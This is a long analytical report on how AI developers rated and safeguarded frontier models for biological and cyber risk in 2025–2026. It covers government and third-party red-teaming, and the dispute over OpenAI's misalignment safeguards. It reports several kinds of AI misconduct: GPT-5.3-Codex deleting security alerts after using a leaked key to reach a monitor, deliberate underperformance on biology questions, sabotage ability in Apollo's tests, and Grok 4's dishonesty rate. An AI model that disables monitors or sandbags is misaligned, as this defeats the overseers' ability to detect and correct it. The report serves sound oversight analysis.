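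A rough calculation from the published margins puts the agent's effect between a loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 15 on abrin scores, and between a loss of 13 and a gain of 11 on anthrax scores. These results are consistent with either a moderate benefit or none, so they are not evidence that the agent made no difference.

More importantly, the study doesn't test the capability threshold. The threshold concerns how much a model without safeguards can help a novice, but these participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product. OpenAI reports the study as a test of its safeguards. In Anthropic's acquisition trial for Claude Opus 4, by contrast, participants used a model without safeguards. In June, OpenAI had written that it was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless proxy tasks, but the card reports no results from such a study. OpenAI therefore gave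 the rating without publishing any controlled evidence of how much the model without safeguards could help novices.

### What the two governments tested

The British and American institutes both worked on ChatGPT Agent before its release, but the results OpenAI published from their work are all about protections. UK AISI tried to get past the biological safeguards. CAISI also had early access to test those safeguards, but the findings OpenAI attributes to it are about the agent's security, specifically whether an attacker could hijack a user's session. A secure product can still give dangerous biological advice, so CAISI's published findings are not evidence for or against the High rating.

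The fullest account is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published that September. UK AISI began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model, meeting the company about once a week. OpenAI gave its testers:

- prototypes of the safeguards that were not public
- versions of the models with some of their guardrails removed
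- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations
- the option of having some protections, and the system that bans accounts, turned off.

A real attacker would have none of this. It makes testing more efficient because testers can study one layer of the defences at a time, but it also makes a successful attack harder to interpret.

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. The institute first developed the attacks against o3 and an older set of safeguards, and they later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so apparently no outsider had confirmed by launch that the patches worked.

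By September, there were more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports across both products. They led OpenAI to change the software, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports it fully resolved or how long the fixes took. It says UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get an ordinary user banned.

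CAISI did quicker and narrower work, and found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. On 25 September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced the collaboration in three paragraphs, gave no findings and referred readers to the companies' blog posts. By contrast, in 2024 the two institutes had published their own scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

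Private testers also examined the biological safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT Agent seemed more resistant to biological misuse than other models it had tested similarly. OpenAI also recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these or decided, on review, that its policy allowed the content.

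### Praise and doubts

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the decision. Nikki Teran, a senior technical consultant at NTI, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for giving the High rating without definitive evidence of risk, and offered this as a model for other developers. Teran also commended the detailed system card and the amount of outside testing.

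Teran praised the policy more than its results. He left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for less restricted access, and how quickly it would catch a malicious user. He described OpenAI as looking for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. But in the card, OpenAI puts blocking first. It trains the model to refuse, checks all of the agent's traffic with automated monitors, and uses bans as a further layer.

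Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, was less impressed by the same card. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the model performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. Stein-Perlman agreed that the agent might meaningfully help novices but thought the same could be true of o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI had never explained why o3 fell short of the High threshold.

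Stein-Perlman also noted that the safeguards had become "load-bearing". OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but now it was arguing that its protections made a possibly dangerous model safe. On two sets of difficult prompts, training alone produced a safe response 88% and 97% of the time, and the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in another set. Stein-Perlman called this moderately robust, but doubted that OpenAI could prevent persistent jailbreaking or that bans would stop someone with several accounts.

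The card has only a short passage on security, and much of it repeats the June blog post almost word for word. OpenAI requires High-standard security controls for a model at this level, mainly to stop someone stealing the weights. It wrote that it had put the "associated safeguards" in place, but did not state whether these included the High security standard. Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI believed it met the standard, but noted that the standard is so vague that an outsider could hardly prove that it didn't.

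The card doesn't discuss the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. The framework calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has High capabilities in any tracked area. OpenAI might argue that this doesn't apply to a model it only treats as High, or it may have written a report and not published it. A related question about what a High rating requires came up in February 2026, over cybersecurity.

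Despite these complaints, Stein-Perlman judged the work similar in quality to that of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and better than that of every other AI company. The two assessments are compatible. Teran was mostly judging whether caution was the right policy, and OpenAI did better on that than on Stein-Perlman's question of whether it had shown its reasoning.

### Why July and not April

OpenAI said it rated ChatGPT Agent differently from o3 because earlier models were already close to the threshold and ChatGPT Agent was slightly better. It argued that each recent gain might look minor by itself, but that several together could put a model over the threshold.

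This worry is sensible, because a company that only compares each new model with the last one could cross a threshold without noticing. But the argument isn't specific to July. It would also have applied to o3 in April, when OpenAI had already seen several rounds of improvement and described its models as on the cusp. Before ChatGPT Agent was released, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* had already argued that OpenAI had not justified its rating of o3, and that o3's results seemed to suggest dangerous biological capabilities and certainly did not rule them out.

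A better case for the change is that the automated tests were poorly suited to measuring ChatGPT Agent's main advance, which was in finding sources and combining them over many steps. Multiple-choice virology questions would mostly miss this, and OpenAI tries to remove answers that a model could look up, because it wants to measure reasoning. An attacker would not care whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or found it online. SecureBio and the invited experts could see the improvement because they used the model for longer tasks.

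OpenAI staff seem to have given the experts' judgement a lot of weight. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that an unprotected ChatGPT Agent could "offer advice closer to a subject matter expert". Barak admitted that OpenAI couldn't be sure whether the model would enable a novice, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the safeguards. Nolan's headline is more definite than anything Barak or the system card claimed, and in the article Nolan explains the rating as meaning that the model can help novices. This is a predictable drawback of precautionary ratings, because readers take them for findings.

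OpenAI's standard of proof had also changed. In April, it decided that o3 was close to the High threshold but had not crossed it, though it had no proof that the model had. In July, it again had no proof that ChatGPT Agent had crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway. Under the July standard, o3 would probably have been rated High too.

The safeguards may explain the timing. OpenAI spent the spring building them, tried early versions on o3, and had UK AISI attack them from May onward. By July, it could treat a model as High without delaying the release for long. The published evidence can't prove that this is why the standard changed, but this explanation fits the sequence of events better than the test scores do. Acting this way would be defensible, since early protections do little harm beyond some unnecessary refusals. But it would also imply that o3 may have needed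 the full protections and gone without them for three months.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, three weeks after ChatGPT Agent, and gave its reasoning version the same High rating. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and said that the model "remains on the cusp". OpenAI now applied the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable, rather than because of cumulative progress.

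The test results again suggested little change since o3. This time SecureBio ran its full question sets ten times each, which makes its results more reliable than those from the small samples it used on ChatGPT Agent.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
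| World-class biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

The unguarded versions of GPT-5 and o3 were also broadly similar when SecureBio questioned them by hand. On OpenAI's own multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, o3 still had the highest score, although it was the model OpenAI had rated below High.

OpenAI did add a test with an indicative threshold. It asked scientists to write up 52 protocols they had used themselves, and built three troubleshooting questions from each. It then gave the test to 12 experts and set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3.

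OpenAI also reused ChatGPT Agent's monitoring models for GPT-5 without testing them again. It cited its "novice uplift safeguard test" as evidence that people could not piece together dangerous information from harmless-looking answers, but the card describes no new study of novices. The only such test OpenAI had described was the quiz from July, in which participants used a different product. GPT-5 was also the first model with this rating that OpenAI let outside developers build into their own software, where it can be hard to tell whether dangerous questions come from the developer or one of the developer's customers.

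Training alone became better at preventing unsafe responses. On difficult prompts written by biology experts, o3 responded safely 83% of the time, ChatGPT Agent 88% and GPT-5 92%. But UK AISI found several ways around GPT-5's refusals, including one that evaded every layer of defence. OpenAI was still patching that vulnerability when it published the system card. The company said that anyone developing the attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

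Both governments also tested GPT-5's biological and chemical capabilities, and such tests give direct evidence of whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI mentioned them in one sentence of the system card, without results, and its September account of the collaboration covers only safeguards and product security.

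## Google DeepMind and xAI: determinations published late or with little detail, 2025

Google DeepMind and xAI also released models in the summer of 2025 that they thought might give dangerous help with biology. They gave outsiders less to check than Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4 or OpenAI had with ChatGPT Agent. Google had drawn complaints that spring for releasing a model weeks before its safety report, and in July xAI also released Grok 4 weeks before its safety report.

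### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card and within days offered the model to all its free users. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental".

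Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card had only a brief section on safety tests, and Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". According to TIME, Google updated the card on 28 April with a 17-page document in which it concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google also mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

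The delay mattered because the public was already using a model that, Google later wrote, had reached the company's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been in public use for a month before Google published details of its tests.

On 29 August, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI UK is an activist group, and Hassabis is the company's chief executive. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to assess the risks of its models before deploying them and to explain how any governments or other outsiders took part. The signatories asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their work.

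Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the March release, so the institute's work could not have informed the release decision.

In a background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI wrote that Google had broken the spirit of its promise to assess risks first and had explicitly broken its promise to explain the role of governments. The second accusation is stronger, because in April Google had declined to answer Fortune's direct questions about UK AISI, which is hard to call an explanation. On risk assessment, Google said it had run its own tests before the release, and it had promised to consider outside results only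 "as appropriate".

Google was not unusually slow, since OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group focused on Google because DeepMind's London headquarters was nearby.

### How an early-warning level differs from a threshold

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It tests its models at intervals, so a model could cross one of these levels between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) therefore sets an "alert threshold" below each level. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next tests.

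When this happens, Google's staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and write a response plan, which an internal governance body must approve. The plan might involve only extra testing or might put the release on hold. If a model reaches the critical level itself, Google must build safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. An internal body must accept it before general release.

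A model can therefore reach the early-warning level while still below the threshold. An early warning alone is a weaker statement than Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning at once. Google wrote that the model had reached the early-warning level for help with CBRN weapons, and that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the first critical level. A model reaches that level if it can give a "low-resourced actor" significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties. Near the end of the card, Google added that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level, and said it had applied safeguards as a precaution.

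Google based the determination mainly on the opinions of 15 experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. They questioned the model about each stage of an attack and then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. Google published none of their estimates.

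Google gave more detail about hacking, reporting that the model solved 3 of the 13 hardest challenges in one set and 4 of 12 in another. For biology and chemistry, it charted the model's scores on three public question sets, all higher than those of earlier Gemini models, but did not give the score that would set off an alert. Outsiders could see that the model had improved, but not why the improvement was enough to change its rating.

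Outside groups also tested the model, but Google did not name them and had only interim results when it published the card. The groups found some of the model's answers specific enough to act on. Other answers had errors that only an expert would notice, which would be a serious obstacle for the novices Google was worried about.

Google gave little detail about its safeguards. It described "interventions" that stop the model from giving dangerous answers, automated and human review of how people use it, and bans for serious misuse. It had teams attack these protections but did not report how often the attacks succeeded. Google kept its threat models secret to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable, but publishing a success rate would have revealed little. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said more about how well their safeguards performed.

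In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said that later analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think did not meet the critical level. Google gave this conclusion in one sentence and did not describe the analysis there. It had revised its framework in September, and the critical level now required help that led to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the lower, early-warning level, although it did better than Deep Think on laboratory questions and about as well on virology.

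Google argued that the revised framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether Deep Think fell short of only the new definition or also of the one that applied when Google released it. The November report also refers to a controlled laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices used AI models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such evidence could help settle the question, but Google called the preliminary results "a useful signal" and did not say what they were.

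### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* catalogue page, and published no model card with it. Researchers at rival companies complained publicly. As Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Marks wondered what tests xAI had run and whether the results would have called for more safeguards.

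In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks gave no results, and xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed.

Barak and Marks worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing. Marks also wrote that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release. Hendrycks denied this, and the public had no evidence to tell who was right.

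xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It does not settle the argument, because xAI reported results for the versions then on sale and did not say when it had first run the tests. But the results themselves were striking. xAI described Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" as its area of highest concern.

| Test | Human experts | Grok 4 for businesses and developers | Grok 4 for consumers |
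|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |
| Finding errors in biology protocols | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |

xAI used only the text questions from the virology test, while 22.1% is the expert average Anthropic used for the version with images. The comparison is therefore probably not exact, though the gap is too large for this to matter much.

xAI did not compare these scores with a capability threshold. An earlier draft of its safety framework had included test scores as thresholds, but it left them out of the final version, which it published at about the same time as the card. Instead, xAI accepted that the model had strong biological and chemical knowledge, and relied on its safeguards to conclude that the overall risk was low. These included "narrow, topically-focused filters" against help with biological and chemical weapons. xAI did not explain how the filters worked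 or how often they failed.

xAI did report that Grok 4 answered almost none of thousands of harmful requests, and at most 1% when testers added jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch found this hard to reconcile with the released model's behavior, writing in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for detailed instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, after xAI published the card. Grok 4 later stopped complying.

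Stein-Perlman suspected that xAI had tested only requests that openly stated an intent to do harm. The card supports this, since xAI wrote that its test requests demonstrated "clear intent" to commit crimes, which a real attacker could leave out. Microsoft tested Grok 4 before offering it to customers and found that it scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests than other models Microsoft sold directly.

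xAI also removed the most useful outside evidence from the card. The original version named UK AISI as a tester and summarised its findings. The institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in making a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models did. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI deleted this on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. It kept the more reassuring claim that "third-party testing" showed Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, but no longer said who the third party was.

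Stein-Perlman did not know why xAI had deleted the passage. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, so it might have asked for the deletion. The passage was much closer to an independent threshold determination than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had published from the government tests of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent.

xAI's new framework did contain a few definite rules, and this made one breach easy to identify. xAI had said it would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. A week later, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. In a later addition to the same critique, Stein-Perlman noted that xAI had excused the result because people would mainly use the model for coding, although the rule had no such exception. Stein-Perlman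 also thought the rule was nearly worthless as a measure of whether a model would escape control, so the breach says more about xAI's attitude to its own rules than about the danger of the model.

### Stein-Perlman's comparison of the four companies

By late August, four companies had said that their best models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Each now had to claim that its safeguards would stop misuse through its own services and that its security would stop theft of the weights. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, assessed both claims for each company.

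| Company and models | Misuse | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Reasonable plan, with decent evidence that the safeguards are fairly robust | Adequate if true, but the exclusion of many insiders is dubious |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Also reasonable, with somewhat weaker evidence than Anthropic's | Nothing substantive published; probably slightly above Security Level 2 |
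| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Almost no information | The claim to meet Security Level 2 is credible, but that level is too low |
| xAI: Grok 4 | Filters unexplained and claims dubious | The claim to stop thieves who don't work for a state is very implausible |

In Stein-Perlman's view, even Anthropic and OpenAI had not made a complete case that their safeguards worked, and it was unclear whether every company kept its safeguards on all the time.

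The security levels come from RAND, a research organisation, and run from 1 to 5. Level 5 is roughly what a company would need to keep out a state. Google chose Level 2 because amateurs with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal a model. Stein-Perlman thought current models needed Level 3 because criminals could steal the weights and let them spread to amateurs. Greenblatt had made much the same argument about Anthropic. This is a problem for any company that bases its security on who would misuse the model rather than who could steal it.

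xAI claimed much more than Google, and offered no evidence. Stein-Perlman pointed out that on the day xAI made the claim, reporters revealed that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. The following week Elon Musk said that an engineer had stolen the company's entire code base. Neither incident proves that an outsider could have taken the weights, but both make xAI's claim harder to believe.

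Stein-Perlman considered misuse through the companies' services a fairly small problem, worth examining mainly to learn whether the companies were honest and on track to handle harder ones. Those included keeping states out of their systems and controlling models that pursue their own goals.

Only Anthropic said it aimed to secure its models against states, and Stein-Perlman did not think the company would be ready in time. Google planned security only up to Level 4, OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI had published no security plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if competitors went ahead without similar ones.

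The plans for models with harmful goals were no firmer:

- Anthropic promised only the written case that its AI R&D-4 threshold requires.
- Google had a good outline, but with too little detail to be credible.
- OpenAI was unclear about when its plan would apply, and would accept some confused arguments for safety.
- xAI planned to measure how often its models lied and train or instruct them to be more honest, which would miss a model that was scheming subtly.

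Apart from the sarin request, the comparison relies on what the companies and the press had published. It shows that Google disclosed little about its safeguards, but they could still have been as strong as Anthropic's. The verdict on xAI's misuse safeguards is better supported, because Stein-Perlman had seen the product fail. xAI had not replied to the criticism of its framework when Stein-Perlman republished it a week later.

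### What changed in 2026

Google raised its security standard in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, explains that for misuse risks the company now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. This partly meets Stein-Perlman's objection. Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. Unlike an early-warning level, a tracked level marks a danger in itself and requires its own safeguards.

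Google did not explain the boundary between significant and severe harm. It wrote that it might involve outside parties "as needed", but did not say when it would do so or what they would see. This was much less than the parliamentarians had asked for.

xAI's reports became more detailed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has separate assessments for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, under a framework that the company had rewritten in December. The Future of Life Institute still gave xAI a failing grade that July and Google DeepMind a C, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

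In August, xAI revised its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publishing it, and this time included a dated list of changes identifying four tests with corrected results. xAI also cited an outside company's test of whether models refuse disguised biological hazards while still completing routine research. Grok 4.6 was the only model to score above 50% on both measures, though a score just above 50% would still mean it often failed to recognise a hazard.

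## GPT-5.3-Codex and the allegation that OpenAI broke its own rules, February 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built to write software and carry out long computing tasks with little supervision. It was the first model the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. Within days, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a new California law by skipping protections that its own framework required at that level. The dispute was largely about the wording of a public document, whereas most disputes over earlier models had been about tests that outsiders could not see.

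### How OpenAI reached the rating

In November 2025, OpenAI called its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, and it later reached the same conclusion about its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the new model reached High, but that it could not rule this out.

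A model is at the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary for High capability but not sufficient, partly because its simulated networks have no defenders to notice and disrupt an attack.

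On professional-level hacking challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex. The system card gives figures for OpenAI's other two tests and for those run by Irregular, an AI security company.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench: flaws in web applications (OpenAI) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range: attacks on simulated networks (OpenAI) | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
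| Network attacks (Irregular) | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (Irregular) | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 52% | 53% |

Most of the improvement in OpenAI's own tests was on the Cyber Range, where a scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. But OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because it wasn't consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is meant to measure consistency. The gap between the two models on CVE-Bench was three percentage points, or about one of the 34 challenges. OpenAI doesn't state the passing scores for these tests, so a reader can't tell whether that one challenge separated a failing score from a passing one.

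Irregular's results don't show an obvious jump either. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53% on the same three sets, matching or beating the new model on each. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the older models with different software. CAISI's experts supplied better evidence that the new model was dangerous by using it to find previously unknown bugs in real software.

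Caution was reasonable given this evidence but, as with ChatGPT Agent, the careful wording didn't last. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the model was the first to "hit" High.

### The safeguards OpenAI listed

Nearly all the safeguards in the card are meant to stop people from misusing the model. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful actions such as stealing credentials, and added an automated monitor that checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then rates how dangerous it is. OpenAI can send risky requests to a weaker model and can suspend or ban accounts. Customers who often need advanced hacking help for defensive work must verify their identity.

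On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 78% of the dangerous prompts and 89% of the dangerous responses. However, only about a quarter of the responses it flagged were dangerous.

OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor and found six, plus 14 that partly worked. They used older models because GPT-5.3-Codex was not yet part of the exercise. OpenAI decided the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release, and took the hours involved as a sign that the monitor was hard to get past. UK AISI built a universal jailbreak in only about ten hours, although its attack relied on repeated tries.

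The GPT-5.3-Codex system card's passage on protecting the model's weights from theft refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", so OpenAI seems to have copied it from the ChatGPT agent card, published seven months earlier.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project's argument, as Nolan reported it, has four steps:

1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
2. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that might deceive its developers, sabotage their work or hide its abilities.
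3. OpenAI deployed the model without those safeguards.
4. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI did not contest the rating. It had written in the card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which would have weakened any argument that a precautionary rating doesn't impose every duty.

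The duty comes from a table in the Preparedness Framework. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and a contribution to better cyberdefence. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Because this last duty concerns use of the model by OpenAI's own staff, any breach of it could have begun before the public release.

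The framework doesn't define "large-scale". But OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring all internal use of Codex through its standard software, including use of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was presumably using its coding agents widely, since it built a monitoring system of that size for them.

The claim that the safeguards were missing rests largely on OpenAI's own words. In an appendix to the framework, the company lists five arguments that it could use, alone or together, to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm:

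- The model can't carry out tasks autonomously.
- It has good values and applies them in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions, even vague ones.
- People and other AI systems oversee it well enough to detect and stop harmful actions.
- It lacks the access it would need to do harm, such as credentials or an internet connection.

OpenAI's internal monitoring reviewed the model's actions only after the fact. The company admitted in the card that this did not prevent harm in a way that was "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It thought the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, and said it was working on better protections. With its admission, OpenAI came close to conceding the third step of the complaint, which leaves the meaning of the rule as the main point in dispute.

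### Two readings of one table

OpenAI had answered the objection before Nolan reported it, in a note near the end of the card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

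The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risks column of the framework's table. That column explains that a model with long-range autonomy that could also get past monitoring or sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off environment) might destroy OpenAI's ability to track every other danger. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some support. Each safeguard is meant to address a risk, and the only risk in that row from a misaligned model is the one that depends on autonomy. The column is titled "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI says it will choose safeguards by working out how harm could plausibly happen. On this view, a model that can't act alone for long doesn't pose the risk, so it doesn't need the safeguards against it.

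But the safeguards column already limits the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could have added an autonomy condition there too. The list in the appendix is an even bigger problem for OpenAI. It includes a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI can use to satisfy the requirement. If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could almost never use that argument and would have had little reason to list it.

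Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, slightly overstated the case when he said the documents didn't look ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when the framework came out in April 2025, said that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but that it was unclear whether autonomy was also needed. This supports OpenAI's claim that the text was ambiguous, but it also means a critic had publicly pointed out the problem ten months before OpenAI "recently" noticed it.

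The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. It is also less demanding than it sounds, because OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing, before using the model widely, that it couldn't act alone. Under OpenAI's reading, the company didn't have that burden of proof and could go ahead as long as nobody had shown that the model could act alone.

### Whether the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. Outsiders could check very little of this. The experts' reasoning is not public, and OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no set threshold. It named one proxy, TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line, but did not report the model's score or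 say what score would have raised concern.

The other results in the card are mixed. Some suggest that the model could work alone for quite a long time:

- OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- CAISI saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours of analysis.
- In one exercise, security alerts blocked the model from finishing. It found a key in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. Evading defences was part of the task, so this isn't evidence of bad intentions, but disabling a monitor is the kind of ability the framework warns about.

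Irregular's tests support OpenAI's position. The model often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. It also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest set, which involves planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to sabotage AI research. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human practitioners. These were short tasks in which Apollo told the model to commit sabotage, so they don't show that it could do so undetected in a real company. But Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do, and OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project relied largely on such an argument. Apollo also found that the model sometimes did badly on purpose when asked about biology or chemistry, which makes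 it riskier to rely on low scores.

OpenAI's framework describes long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps to cause a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. Yet OpenAI had rated the model High because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end. The abilities differ because long-range autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack requires it. Still, it is hard to see how OpenAI could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy while unsure whether it could automate cyber operations.

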